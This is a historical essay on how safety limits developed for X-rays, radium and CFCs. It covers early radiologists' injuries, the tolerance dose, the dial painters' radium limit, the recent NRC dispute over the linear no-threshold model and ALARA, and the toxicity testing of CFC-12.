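Kienböck rejected individual sensitivity too, and proposed giving a few large doses without waiting for redness. His opponents objected that this removed the only warning a doctor had. They were wrong about the cause of the burns, but his method was indeed dangerous unless doctors could measure the dose. In 1902 his supporter Guido Holzknecht introduced the first dose meter for clinics, a yellow disk that darkened under X-rays. Holzknecht later paid £1,450 in damages for burns inflicted that year.

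The third position, that X-rays did no harm, gave people no reason to take precautions. In 1897 the editor of the *American X-Ray Journal* could find no rational basis for "the belief that X-rays ever injured in any instance human tissue". *Radiation Evangelists* (2020) presents the journal's founder, Heber Robarts, as the best example of the early enthusiasts who fought off skeptics and eventually became casualties themselves. A milder version of this position was almost as harmful. The Philadelphia doctor Charles Leonard argued that nobody should blame X-rays for an injury until they had ruled out every other cause. Leonard later lost an arm to cancer caused by X-rays and died of the disease in 1913.

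### William Rollins's precautions

Rollins, the Boston dentist who tested his shielding with photographic plates, did not wait for the argument to end. In July 1896 he was already recommending a protective glove. His later advice was to reduce every exposure that served no purpose:

- Enclose the tube in a box that X-rays cannot penetrate.
- Leave an opening only large enough for a beam that covers the area under examination.
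- Cover the rest of the patient with shielding material.
- Keep the beam off the observer, and put leaded glass over the fluorescent screen.
- Use the smallest exposure that will do the job.

None of this depended on knowing how X-rays injured tissue. Enclosing the tube in a box with a small hole protects people from whatever the tube emits in straight lines.

The plate test let operators check the box for leaks with plates they already owned. Manufacturers kept making plates more sensitive, so that less radiation would fog them, and an operator who kept to Rollins's seven minutes would have been applying a stricter standard every few years.

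In February 1901 Rollins published an experiment on two guinea pigs. He put them in grounded metal chambers, which kept out electric charge but let X-rays in, and exposed them for two hours. They died 8 and 11 days later. If static electricity caused X-ray injuries, the chambers should have protected them. The paper left out many details, and the experiment had no comparison group, so the chambers themselves might have killed the animals. In January 1902 he repeated it, adding two guinea pigs that were kept in the same chambers without X-rays. The exposed animals died and the others lived.

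Two weeks after the first paper, E. A. Codman replied in the same journal. He wrote that large hospitals used X-rays every day without harm, and that this "should be put in blacker type than the death of two guinea pigs". In his 1902 review of published injuries, he put the rate at one case in 5,000.

That could reasonably reassure a patient having one picture taken, but not the operators, who were present for all 5,000. Walter Dodd, who ran the X-ray apparatus at Codman's hospital, Massachusetts General, had severe skin damage by November 1896, his first skin grafts in July 1897, and cancer in his fingers by 1902.

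Rollins's advice was also inconvenient. Doctors liked to examine patients directly on a fluorescent screen because it was quick, which put the doctor in front of the beam. Few operators used lead-lined boxes. Injuries to patients seemed to be declining, which made his precautions look unnecessary.

Herzig offers another reason. Many X-ray workers knew the danger and carried on, and their colleagues honored them as martyrs to science. At one professional dinner in 1920, so many guests were missing a hand that nobody could cut the chicken. Much of Herzig's evidence comes from eulogies and memoirs, which are better evidence of how the profession honored its injured than of why they took the risk. That admiration would still have given the profession less reason to prevent injuries.

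By White's count, Rollins wrote at least 183 articles, and in 1903 he published the 400-page *Notes on X-light*. That year, also in Boston, Percy Brown set up the X-ray department at Boston Children's Hospital. Within a year his fingers and nails were damaged, according to Time's *Medicine Without Armor*.

### Why the tester became the victim

Operators who held a hand in the beam were judging its "hardness", meaning how well the X-rays penetrated. Hardness depended on the vacuum inside the tube, which changed as the tube warmed up and as it aged. Operators therefore had to repeat the test, exposing the hand for patient after patient, while a patient might have only one picture taken in a lifetime.

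In 2010 Gerrit Kemerink and colleagues in Maastricht X-rayed a dead person's hand with a surviving machine from 1896. *Characteristics of a First-Generation X-Ray System* (2011) puts the skin dose for one picture at about 74 milligray, a unit of absorbed radiation, compared with 0.05 on a modern machine, and the exposure would have taken 90 minutes instead of 21 milliseconds. According to AuntMinnie's *Dutch researchers revive 115-year-old x-ray machine*, the old machine gave only about ten times the modern dose with modern plates. The higher figure is partly an estimate that allows for the slow plates of 1896.

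Skin usually reddens after about 2,000 milligray in one sitting, so a single picture from this machine would not have burned anyone. The dean's hair loss suggests that some early sittings delivered far more. If an operator had used a hand to check the Maastricht machine's beam for half a minute, ten times a day, 300 days a year, the hand would have received about 1,200 milligray a year at the same distance, more than sixteen times the dose from one picture. A stronger tube or a shorter distance would have raised the dose.

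Sister Blandina, who began X-ray work in Cologne in 1898, tested tubes this way and also held nervous patients and children still with her bare hands. Her hands were red and swollen after six months. Surgeons eventually amputated her fingers, her hand and her arm, and she died in 1916.

Manufacturers sold a cheap pasteboard "phantom hand" that operators could hold up to the screen instead of their own, and other instruments gave numerical readings. These tools came into common use only after 1900.

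### From personal advice to published rules

In May 1901 a British X-ray journal recommended limits on how long doctors should expose patients. Heinrich Albers-Schönberg, the Hamburg doctor who edited the leading German journal, cut those limits to a quarter in 1903, allowing less than four minutes at 30 centimeters, at most three times a day. He also recommended lead around the tube and between the tube and the operator, and told doctors to stop testing tubes with their hands. He pointed out that damaged skin would end a doctor's career in surgery or obstetrics. His own skin was already damaged, and he died of his X-ray injuries in 1921.

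These limits were informed guesses, since nobody had studied how injury varied with dose. They also rested on the assumption that some exposure was low enough to do no harm. That same year Albers-Schönberg found that X-rays could sterilize guinea pigs without leaving a mark on their skin, so doctors could no longer take unmarked skin as proof that the body was uninjured. Later studies found that many radiologists were producing no sperm.

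Protective equipment spread quickly in Germany. An English visitor to a 1905 meeting saw gloves, aprons, spectacles and a dummy in full X-ray armor. But many operators who avoided the main beam ignored the X-rays that scattered off whatever it struck. Others stood behind the tube's target, believing that X-rays came out only at the front. Kienböck had made the same mistake, even though he was right about what caused the burns.

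In 1913 the German Röntgen Society issued a sheet of voluntary rules for clinics and tube workshops to post on the wall. The rules set a minimum of 2 millimeters of lead for lengthy exposures and allowed workers to refuse to work without adequate protection. The thickness was a compromise that still let doctors work, and little or no laboratory evidence supported it. The British Röntgen Society followed with its own rules in 1915. In 1928 an international congress created a committee on X-ray and radium protection, which later based its advice on a "tolerance dose".

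It is hard to say how much the rules themselves reduced harm. Estimates based on the German memorial book suggest that X-ray work was already far less deadly for people who started in the first years of the twentieth century, before any society had issued rules, than for those who started in 1896.

Better photography probably explains much of the improvement. A picture of a hand took 15 to 20 minutes in 1896 and half a second or less in 1913 (Schusser, *Light and Shadow*, 2021). Doctors wanted shorter exposures because patients move and blur the picture, and the lower dose was mostly a side effect. The people who built the machines benefited less. Otto Schreiber joined a manufacturer in Erlangen to improve its X-ray technology in 1907, four years after Albers-Schönberg's advice. His injuries appeared in 1909, and he died in 1924 at 37.

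### Did it take a lawsuit?

Serwer argues that the profession promoted protection mainly when it felt threatened by courts, newspapers or insurers, and did little otherwise, even though its own members suffered much of the harm. The order of events provides a rough test of this claim.

| Period | Outside pressure | Known harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896–1898 | Newspaper outcry from 1897; an unsuccessful German lawsuit | Burns; lasting skin damage on operators' hands | Surveys and reassurance; some advice to shorten exposures |
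| 1900–1903 | Successful lawsuits | First cancers, late 1902 | British limits, 1901; Albers-Schönberg's rules, 1903 |
| 1904–1915 | More court cases; fear of regulation | Sterility; more cancers and deaths | German principles, 1910; German rules, 1913; British rules, 1915 |
| 1921–1928 | Newspaper alarm over a radiologist's death | Fatal blood diseases | National committees; international committee, 1928 |

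The early dates fit well with the view that lawsuits prompted the first protection rules. Operators had damaged hands by 1897, and for years most of them accepted this as a minor drawback of the work. The British limits of 1901 came before anyone had reported an X-ray cancer, and their stated purpose was to prevent lawsuits. Albers-Schönberg wrote his rules soon after a patient sued a German doctor for 36,000 marks, and he cited such cases as a reason for them. The German society's principles of 1910 came from a doctor who often testified in court, and they required members to carry liability insurance. Radium also injured people's fingers, but it brought no lawsuits in those years, and nobody wrote rules for it.

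Other causes also contributed in the same years. Kienböck published his experiments in December 1900, and without them the new rules might have recommended grounded aluminum. Serwer accepts that the experiments may have been necessary but argues that they were not enough. Albers-Schönberg also knew about x-ray cancer by 1903, because doctors in his city had seen a case in October 1902.

The later dates fit Serwer's argument less clearly. The British rules of 1915 followed a German example, and no particular scandal seems to have prompted them. When the British radiologist Ironside Bruce died in 1921, newspapers questioned the shielding of X-ray tubes, and the Röntgen Society sneered at the press. National committees did follow, but the international one was not formed until 1928. Serwer also counts threats that doctors only imagined, which allows almost any rule to fit the argument. For example,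 doctors feared a public outcry over sterility, while newspapers remained more interested in burns.

The United States fits Serwer's argument least well. It had 26 of the 54 cancers reported between 1903 and 1911, and patients there sued too. In 1898 a New York medical journal responded to the lawsuits by calling for doctors to form defense unions against "shyster" lawyers. The next year the New York journalist John Dennis campaigned for the state to license X-ray operators and make injuring a patient a crime. Yet the American profession made little organized effort to promote protection before the First World War.

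Serwer's explanation is that engineers and tube makers in Germany and Britain belonged to X-ray societies on equal terms with doctors. They understood shielding, had less income at stake than the doctors, and were more easily shocked by the injuries. American doctors gave engineers and tube makers only a lower class of membership.

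## Radium and the tolerance dose, 1917 to the present: limits set from observed injuries

The early German and British rules specified how much lead X-ray workers should use, but not how much radiation a person could safely receive. To set such a limit, doctors needed a way to measure exposure, and for years they used human skin to measure it.

Their unit was the *erythema dose*, the amount of X-rays that would redden the skin when given in one sitting. A clinic specified the tube's voltage and current, the size of the beam, the distance to the patient and the time the redness took to appear, and expressed other exposures as multiples or fractions of that dose. But redness depends on the patient's age and complexion, and judging it depends on how well the observer sees color. One definition specified the skin of a young blonde. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, different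 observers' figures could be off by 200 or 300%, although a single observer could often repeat a result to within 50%.

In 1928 radiologists adopted the *roentgen*, a unit that measures X-rays by their effect on air instead of skin. X-rays knock electrons off air molecules, and an instrument can collect the resulting electric charge. One roentgen releases one electrostatic unit of charge in a cubic centimeter of air under standard conditions. Clinics could now compare doses and measure exposures far too small to redden skin, but they still had to decide which exposures were safe.

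Later units describe what happens in the body. The *gray* measures the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The *sievert* adjusts that figure for the type of radiation, because some types do more damage for the same energy. For X-rays, one roentgen corresponds to about 10 millisieverts.

### Mutscheller's one hundredth

The American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a numerical limit in 1924 and published it the next year. He had studied doctors and technicians who worked in shielded rooms. From the tube's current and voltage, the filters, the distance and the hours of work, he estimated that they received about a tenth of an erythema dose each month. None showed signs of injury. He divided that exposure by ten and recommended one hundredth of an erythema dose per month as a *tolerance dose*, an amount the body could supposedly take indefinitely without harm.

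If an erythema dose is about 6,000 millisieverts, the calculation in modern units is:

- exposure of the healthy workers: 6,000 ÷ 10 = 600 millisieverts a month
- recommended limit: 600 ÷ 10 = 60 millisieverts a month, or 720 a year

Lambert rounds this to 700. The recommended international limit for workers is now an average of 20 millisieverts a year, and the American legal limit is 50. The conversion is rough, because faint reddening can begin at about 2,000 millisieverts, and using that figure would make Mutscheller's limit only 240 a year.

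The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert independently proposed almost the same limit, a tenth of an erythema dose per year, according to a presentation from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Sievert had reasoned in a similar way, so the agreement was less reassuring than it looked.

Mutscheller's evidence came entirely from workers who seemed well, so he could not calculate a safety margin, the gap between a permitted level and the lowest level known to do harm. Dividing the workers' exposure by ten made his limit more cautious, but he could not know how far their exposure was from a dangerous one.

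He also could not have seen most of the cancers. In 1924 the first published shielding rules were only eleven years old, and X-ray workers who died of skin cancer died, on average, about 30 years after they started the work. Specialists still believed that a dose too low to injure the skin could not cause cancer. A 1934 tally of more than 200 radiologists who had apparently died of radiation-induced cancers did not change their minds, perhaps because many of the dead had also been badly burned.

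A burn requires a minimum dose, so a large enough reduction in dose prevents it completely. But if the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, a tenth of the dose still carries a tenth of the risk. American advisers estimated in 1993 that every 10 millisieverts would cause about 4 fatal cancers per 10,000 workers. At that rate, a worker who received 700 millisieverts in a year would have a 2.8% chance of dying from a cancer caused by that year's work.

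Official committees nevertheless adopted the tolerance dose. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) gives the international tolerance dose of 1934 as 0.2 roentgens a day, which the American committee halved in 1936. The American figure, roughly 300 millisieverts a year, applied to workers on the atomic bomb project during the Second World War. The international committee's early advice also put some emphasis on leisure and recommended an outdoor hobby.

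### The dial painters

From 1917, American factories hired young women to paint watch and instrument dials with a mixture of radium and zinc sulfide, which glows when radium's radiation strikes it. The painters found that they could work faster and earn more if they shaped the tip of the brush between their lips. Each time, they swallowed a little radium.

The body deposits some of that radium in the bones, where it stays almost indefinitely and irradiates the surrounding tissue. A painter could accumulate a dangerous amount over several years without feeling ill.

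The first bone cancer among the painters appeared in 1923. The next year Theodore Blum, a New York dentist, described a jaw disease in former dial painters and called it "radium jaw". Lambert writes that Blum attributed it to phosphorus, which was known to rot the jaws of match workers, but the name suggests he at least suspected radium. In 1925 Harrison Martland, a New Jersey pathologist, recognized that radium was causing the bone damage and began studying the painters.

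Five dial painters sued their employer, the U.S. Radium Corporation. Elizabeth Hughes, a scientist who testified for them in April 1928, had measured the radioactivity of their breath. Radium decays into radon, a gas that the lungs exhale, so a breath test can detect radium in a living person's bones. Hughes had once worked at the American measurement institute now called NIST. According to NIST, she told the court that radium had burned the hands of almost everyone who handled it directly. Laboratories, including the institute's own, told their scientists to follow safety procedures.

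U.S. Radium could therefore have known that its product was dangerous to touch. Burned fingers did not show that swallowed radium would stay in the bones, so this testimony is weaker evidence that managers foresaw the painters' disease. But laboratory workers were already taking precautions against radium without knowing that it stayed in the bones, and the factory could have done the same.

Washington State University (2016) summarizes the most important precaution as "Don't eat the paint". The Department of Labor forbade brush-tipping in 1929, and no dial painter who started in the 1930s or later took in a significant amount of radium.

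Other people swallowed radium deliberately. Between 1925 and 1930, Americans bought 400,000 bottles of a radium tonic that supposedly cured everything from stomach ulcers to impotence. The industrialist and golfer Eben Byers drank about a thousand bottles and died. Lambert credits his case with encouraging stricter control.

Researchers later traced as many exposed people as they could. According to Washington State University, they found 3,500 of the roughly 6,000 people they wanted to study and measured 2,500. Lambert reports 55 bone cancers among nearly 3,000 women who had painted dials. About a third of the women died of some form of cancer. Radium did not cause all of those deaths, since about a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, but bone cancer is so rare that radium must have caused nearly all of the 55 cases.

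### A tenth of a microgram

In 1941 the American military needed luminous instruments, and dial-painting factories were expanding. The industry asked the government for safety rules. The committee that wrote them included Martland, the MIT physicist Robley Evans and representatives of two radium companies. The National Bureau of Standards published the committee's recommendations that May in *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound*.

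The committee recommended that anyone with more than 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body change occupation immediately. A microgram of radium has a radioactivity of one microcurie, so people also call this the 0.1-microcurie limit.

The committee based the limit on 27 people whom doctors had observed for about a decade and whose radium Evans and others had measured. Injury seemed to require at least 1 microgram, and the lowest amount found in someone who had died was 1.2 micrograms. The committee divided 1 microgram by ten to get a limit of 0.1 microgram. Its members then asked themselves whether they would be comfortable with their own children carrying that much radium, and all of them said yes.

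Even if all 27 people had carried less than a microgram of radium and stayed healthy, the true injury rate could still have been as high as 11% by the rule of three. Many of them were injured, so the number of healthy people with small amounts of radium was less than 27.

The committee wanted employers to measure the radium in workers' bodies before anyone felt ill. It warned that poisoning had no reliable early symptoms and that blood counts could not reveal its first stages. Employers could instead use a breath test, taken after the worker had been away from the workroom for at least 12 hours, long enough to clear any radon inhaled there. One trillionth of a curie of radon per liter of breath indicated about 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body.

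Most of the handbook concerned housekeeping. Employers were to use an adhesive that tasted bad and forbid painters to point brushes with their lips or fingers. Supervisors would inspect painters' hands under an argon lamp, which showed stray paint. Cleaners had to wet-mop floors because sweeping raised dust. Employers also had to tell each new worker about all known dangers.

The committee had separate limits for radium in the body, radon in the air and gamma rays from the paint, each based on people who faced only one of these hazards. Dial painters faced all three together, which the limits did not cover, so the committee told employers to stay well below every limit.

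### How the radium limit fared

Later follow-up showed that the committee had overestimated the lowest harmful amount of radium. Researchers found cancers in 24 of about 300 people with radium in their bodies, and the smallest amount in any of the cancer cases they had studied most closely was 0.45 microcuries. Although this was less than half the supposed minimum for injury, it was still four and a half times the limit, so the safety margin had been large enough to cover the error.

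Another mistake made the limit stricter. Many of the people studied had also taken in mesothorium, a different radioactive form of radium, which the early measurements did not count separately. Mesothorium therefore caused some of the damage attributed to ordinary radium.

The limit remained essentially unchanged in the 1990s. Evans concluded from decades of data that there was a threshold, an amount of radium below which no injury occurred. Critics rejected this conclusion. A threshold would explain the lack of cancers among people with very little radium, but a small risk could also have caused no cancers in so few people.

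Mutscheller and the 1941 committee both divided by ten, but the committee started from an amount that had injured people. The injuries had also had more time to appear. Some painters had swallowed radium more than twenty years earlier, and bone cancers had already developed. Because radium stays in the body, Evans could measure it long after the exposure, whereas X-rays leave nothing similar to measure. The injuries were also unusual enough for doctors to connect them with the work.

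The limit's good record is partly due to the ban on brush-tipping. Once painters stopped putting brushes in their mouths, hardly any of them came near 0.1 micrograms, so the record provides little direct evidence about what would have happened if thousands of people had carried the full permitted amount.

The radium cases also helped with a substance that had no human victims yet. In 1944 scientists on the bomb project needed a limit for plutonium, which also settles in bone. They calculated how much plutonium would deliver radiation energy at the same rate as 0.1 micrograms of radium, and arrived at 5 micrograms. Animal experiments then suggested that plutonium was more harmful than this calculation implied, and in 1945 the project cut the limit to a fifth. Evans later put the method in the form of a ratio:

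plutonium's toxicity in people ÷ radium's toxicity in people = plutonium's toxicity in dogs ÷ radium's toxicity in dogs

Researchers could measure every term in this equation except plutonium's toxicity in people. Their estimate of it depended on assuming that dogs and people differ in the same way for radium and plutonium.

### Some risk at every dose

The geneticist Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. He argued that the risk rose in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. If the same was true of people, there could be no tolerance dose. Klos and Rentetzi (2026), in *Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis*, attribute the slow official response to unresolved scientific disputes, institutional caution and the difficulty of turning genetics into binding rules.

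In 1949, experts from the United States, Britain and Canada met at Chalk River, Ontario, and accepted that even a very small exposure might carry some risk. They advised keeping all exposures "as low as practicable". In 1954 the American committee replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose".

The *linear no-threshold model* expresses this assumption mathematically:

extra risk of cancer = *k* × dose

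Researchers estimate *k* from people who received large doses, mainly survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, and extend the straight line down to zero. On this model every limit permits some harm, so a committee has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Year | Approximate yearly limit for workers | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 700 millisieverts | Workers with no visible injury |
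| 1936 | 300 | Workers with no visible injury |
| 1949 | 150, to the bone marrow | Animal research; possible risk at any dose |
| 1957–58 | 50 | Fear of inherited damage |
| 1990 | 20 on average (the US kept 50) | Cancer among bomb survivors |

Much of the early concern was about inherited damage, and it was partly mistaken. A first analysis of children born to bomb survivors seemed to show a change in the ratio of boys to girls, but later analyses did not support it. By the mid-1990s nobody had observed inherited radiation damage in humans. Leukemia had appeared among the survivors, however, followed decades later by other cancers. The lower limits had been protecting workers from cancer all along, because reducing exposure would reduce either harm.

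In 1977 the international commission based its advice on three principles. Any use of radiation must do more good than harm, individual doses must stay below a limit, and even below that limit people should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking costs into account. The X-ray machines that nearly all shoe shops had in the 1940s and 1950s would have failed the first test. They were used to view children's feet in new shoes, and according to Lambert they did little except keep the children amused.

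In medicine, a limit can leave much avoidable exposure in place. In 1990 British advisers estimated that hospitals could avoid nearly half the total dose patients received from medical examinations. A later survey found that the dose for the same examination varied more than tenfold between hospitals.

### Alice Stewart and X-rays in pregnancy

In 1958 the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart and colleagues published a study that linked X-rays during pregnancy with leukemia in children. Doctors commonly took these X-rays to measure the mother's pelvis before birth, a practice Rollins had warned against half a century earlier.

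Medical authorities rejected Stewart's finding until other researchers repeated it. A 1989 estimate attributed about 5% of childhood cancers to these X-rays, or about 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States. Lambert suggests that earlier action on Stewart's work could have prevented these cases. It would probably have prevented many, though some of the X-rays may have been medically necessary.

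If 75 cases were 5% of the total, Britain had about 1,500 childhood cancers a year. No obstetrician could have noticed that X-rays caused some of them, because nothing distinguished those children from the others. Detecting the effect required comparing large numbers of families.

By then, experts had assumed for nine years that every dose carried a risk, but they had applied that assumption mainly in rules for workers. The US government created the Federal Radiation Council in 1959 to set general guidance, but the council explicitly excluded patients whom doctors exposed to radiation on purpose. Under current British guidance, obstetricians should not consider X-rays if another diagnostic tool is available.

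### The dispute since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. He also told it to consider "determinate" limits, below which a facility would need to take few further precautions. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticized the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

The commission had considered similar demands before. In 2015, petitioners asked it to double the limit for workers, raise the public's limit to match, and drop ALARA, on the theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. It refused in 2021, citing a lack of compelling evidence for that theory.

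In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its response to the order, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The commission proposed to keep the linear model because it had found no alternative with enough scientific support, and it rejected determinate limits for cancer. According to one analysis it cited, if a threshold existed, it would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, well below the annual limit of 50 for American workers.

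People who doubt the model have a good point about the evidence at low doses. Suppose a group of people each receive 10 millisieverts. On the 1993 estimate, 4 in 10,000 of them will die of a resulting cancer, while about 2,000 in 10,000 will die of solid cancers anyway. In a group of *N* people, the extra deaths number 0.0004*N*, and the ordinary deaths vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 × *N*), or 0.4√*N*. For the extra deaths to exceed two standard deviations:

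0.0004*N* > 0.8√*N*, so *N* > 4,000,000

Researchers would have to follow four million people until they died and know exactly how many cancer deaths to expect without the radiation. Smoking or diet could easily hide the difference.

By the same calculation, counting cancers cannot establish a threshold at such doses either, so the argument depends on biology. Cells repair damaged DNA, and the commission acknowledged that this complicates a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. But its staff had argued in 2012 that a threshold would require repair to work perfectly at low doses, or a single track of radiation to be harmless. They considered both unlikely.

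The commission proposed removing ALARA from its regulations. It argued that facilities had come to adopt any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit, and that many spent far more than was worthwhile under its own guidelines. In place of ALARA it proposed a "graded approach", with stricter measures as doses near the limit. "We're just removing the ambiguity," the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Nieh expected little change at existing large reactors, but thought that clearer rules could help companies build new, smaller ones faster.

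Opponents argue that the commission still accepts the science but has dropped the precaution that follows from it. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes this argument in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*. Representative Diana DeGette, who cosponsored a 2024 law to speed up nuclear licensing, called ALARA "a foundational safeguard" in an interview quoted in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). The nuclear engineer Katy Huff argued that weaker rules without new research would not speed up nuclear construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026).

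Supporters of nuclear power are divided. The America First Policy Institute wants the commission to go further and order a scientific reassessment of the linear model by a set deadline. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports keeping the model but has concerns about other parts of the proposal, as McGuire explained in the group's public comment.

One can believe that every dose carries some risk and still want a point at which facilities can stop spending money to reduce doses. ALARA was meant to provide that point through the word "reasonably". The graded approach aims only to keep doses under the limit. Under the commission's own model, a worker who receives 50 millisieverts a year has five times the risk of one who receives 10, although both doses are legal.

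The commission's numerical limits would stay the same, but workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed low enough, and facilities could apply for higher limits for members of the public. When asked whether doses might gradually rise, the commission answered that its limits are well below levels associated with health effects, which resembles the old argument for a tolerance dose.

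The savings the commission projects are modest, about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, though it could not put a figure on every benefit. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA. AIP reported that the commission would issue its final rules in November 2026, but they had not appeared by early December.

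## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1928 to the present: a hazard outside every test

Unlike the committee that set the radium limit in 1941, which started from people whom radium had already injured, the chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had no victims to study. They tested the gas on animals before anyone sold it and compared it with the gases it would replace. They correctly concluded that it would not poison people or catch fire in ordinary use. Decades later, CFCs damaged the ozone layer, miles overhead, through chemistry that nobody knew in 1930.

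### The refrigerators of the 1920s

A refrigerator cools its contents by evaporating a liquid in a sealed pipe, then compresses the vapor back into a liquid outside the cabinet. In the 1920s the liquid was usually ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are toxic, and the pipes sometimes leaked. EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas* points out that ammonia and sulfur dioxide smell so strong that people noticed a leak quickly. But methyl chloride has only a faint smell.

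Sellers presented methyl chloride's lack of odor as an advantage. Cincinnati Magazine's *Refrigeration Was A Wonderful Invention When It Wasn't Trying To Kill You* reprints a 1923 advertisement that called the gas "harmless, odorless and non-poisonous". When a report blamed it for two deaths in Connecticut, Time magazine defended it as wholly safe, citing laboratory experiments and 25 years of use in the French Navy. But the navy's clean record came from ships with trained crews, so it was weak evidence that the gas was safe for a family asleep near a leaking refrigerator.

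In August 1929 Chicago reported a series of deaths from refrigerators that used methyl chloride. That month Kegel, McNally and Pope (1929), in *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators*, noted that such poisoning had been so rare that textbooks mentioned it briefly or not at all. Few people had been near the gas before it was used in home refrigerators.

Many histories also blame a refrigerant for a much larger disaster that was actually caused by burning X-ray film. On May 15, 1929, nitrocellulose film in a basement storeroom of the Cleveland Clinic overheated and gave off poisonous gas, which spread through ducts to every room, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Grief Would Be Defeat*. The disaster killed 123 people. Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Clinic Disaster* attributes the heat to an unguarded light bulb, while other accounts list a leaking steam pipe or a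 cigarette as possible causes. Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010) instead blames a methyl chloride leak for an explosion that killed more than 100 people in a Cleveland hospital that year, and EBSCO's account also describes a refrigerant explosion there.

The error may have arisen because a later chemical analysis listed methyl chloride among the gases the film produced. In any case, if Invention & Technology is right that the search for a safer refrigerant began in the fall of 1928, the fire could not have started it.

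### How Midgley and Henne chose the gas

Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, wanted a new refrigerant for the company's Frigidaire division. He gave the job to Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had introduced lead into gasoline. Kettering recalled in *Twice in a Lifetime* that the gas could not burn, poison, irritate or cost too much. Apart from the price, every requirement concerned people near the machine.

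Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne had no theory that could predict whether a compound was poisonous. Decades later *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*, a review written for cosmetic chemists, still found no foolproof way to deduce toxicity from a chemical's structure. Midgley and Henne did have a pattern in the periodic table. Among the elements that form suitable gases, compounds became less flammable toward the right of the table and less toxic toward the top, and fluorine is at the top right.

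Fluorine was a surprising choice, since many of its compounds are deadly. A mistake in a reference book helped lead the chemists to it. The book gave the boiling point of carbon tetrafluoride as −15°C, about right for a refrigerator. The true figure is −128°C, but by the time the chemists discovered this they were already thinking about fluorine. They settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12, which has one carbon atom, two chlorine atoms and two fluorine atoms and boils at about −30°C.

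They made it by reacting carbon tetrachloride, a dry-cleaning fluid, with antimony trifluoride:

3 CCl₄ + 2 SbF₃ → 3 CCl₂F₂ + 2 SbCl₃

They put a guinea pig under a bell jar with a few grams of the product. A physician present expected it to gasp and die, but it seemed well. They then made a second batch and tested it on another animal, which died.

In a 1937 address, Midgley explained what had happened. The team had found only five one-ounce bottles of antimony trifluoride in the country, and four of them contained an impurity. This was a water-containing salt that produced the poison gas phosgene, according to *CFC development* (Hamilton, 1997), an online summary of Midgley's articles. The chemists had picked the one good bottle first by accident. Midgley thought they would have dropped the idea if they had started with any of the others.

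The first trial nearly produced a false alarm. The animal survived, but it could have died if the chemists had opened a different bottle, so either result would have proved hardly anything about CFC-12. Midgley's team did at least investigate the later deaths, and found that simple washing removed the impurity.

### What the safety tests covered

Midgley then asked the US Bureau of Mines for an independent toxicity study, with Frigidaire's cooperation. Sayers, Yant and colleagues wrote in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* (1930) that the public would be breathing the vapor of an organic fluorine compound for the first time. They said they had concentrated on health and explosion hazards because the new gas was meant to reduce them. Frigidaire chose the gas for commercial use before the bureau had finished its study, based on the bureau's results so far and another laboratory's preliminary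 work.

The Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested products for the insurance industry, compared the new gases with those already in use. Its investigators put 12 guinea pigs in a chamber at each concentration. They took out three after five minutes, three after half an hour, three after an hour and the last three after two hours. They then watched the animals for two to ten days or examined their organs. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* describes the classes that came out of this work, of which these are the main ones:

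| Class | Exposure that killed or seriously injured guinea pigs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5–1% for 5 minutes | Sulfur dioxide |
| 2 | 0.5–1% for 30 minutes | Ammonia |
| 3 | 2–2.5% for 1 hour | Chloroform, carbon tetrachloride |
| 4 | 2–2.5% for 2 hours | Methyl chloride |
| 6 | No injury at 20% for 2 hours | CFC-12 |

Carbon dioxide fell between classes 4 and 6, so on this scale CFC-12 was safer to breathe than carbon dioxide.

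The groups were tiny. If three animals survive the full two hours, the true death rate could still be as high as 63%, by the formula behind the rule of three. The investigators made up for this with very large doses. If a refrigerator leaked a kilogram of CFC-12 into a closed kitchen of 30 cubic meters, the air would contain about 0.7% CFC-12, a thirtieth of the concentration the guinea pigs survived. A kilogram of sulfur dioxide in the same kitchen would reach about 1.3%, more than enough to kill or badly injure a guinea pig in five minutes.

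Midgley gave a more theatrical demonstration at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930. He filled his lungs with CFC-12 and breathed it out over a candle, which went out. Kettering's *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr* presents this as showing that the gas neither poisoned people nor burned. It was good salesmanship, but a single breath by one man was far weaker evidence than the guinea pig tests. Later work supported Midgley on flammability, with Jones and Scott (1946) describing CFC-12 in *Extinction of Propane & Butane Flames by Dichlorodifluromethane* as very efficient at quenching methane flames.

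Later research also largely confirmed the judgment about toxicity. National Academies Press' *Fluorocarbon 12* reports that two volunteers breathed air containing 1% CFC-12 for two and a half hours, and the only effect was a 7% drop in their scores on a coordination test. Rats and mice exposed to lower concentrations for two years showed no sign of cancer.

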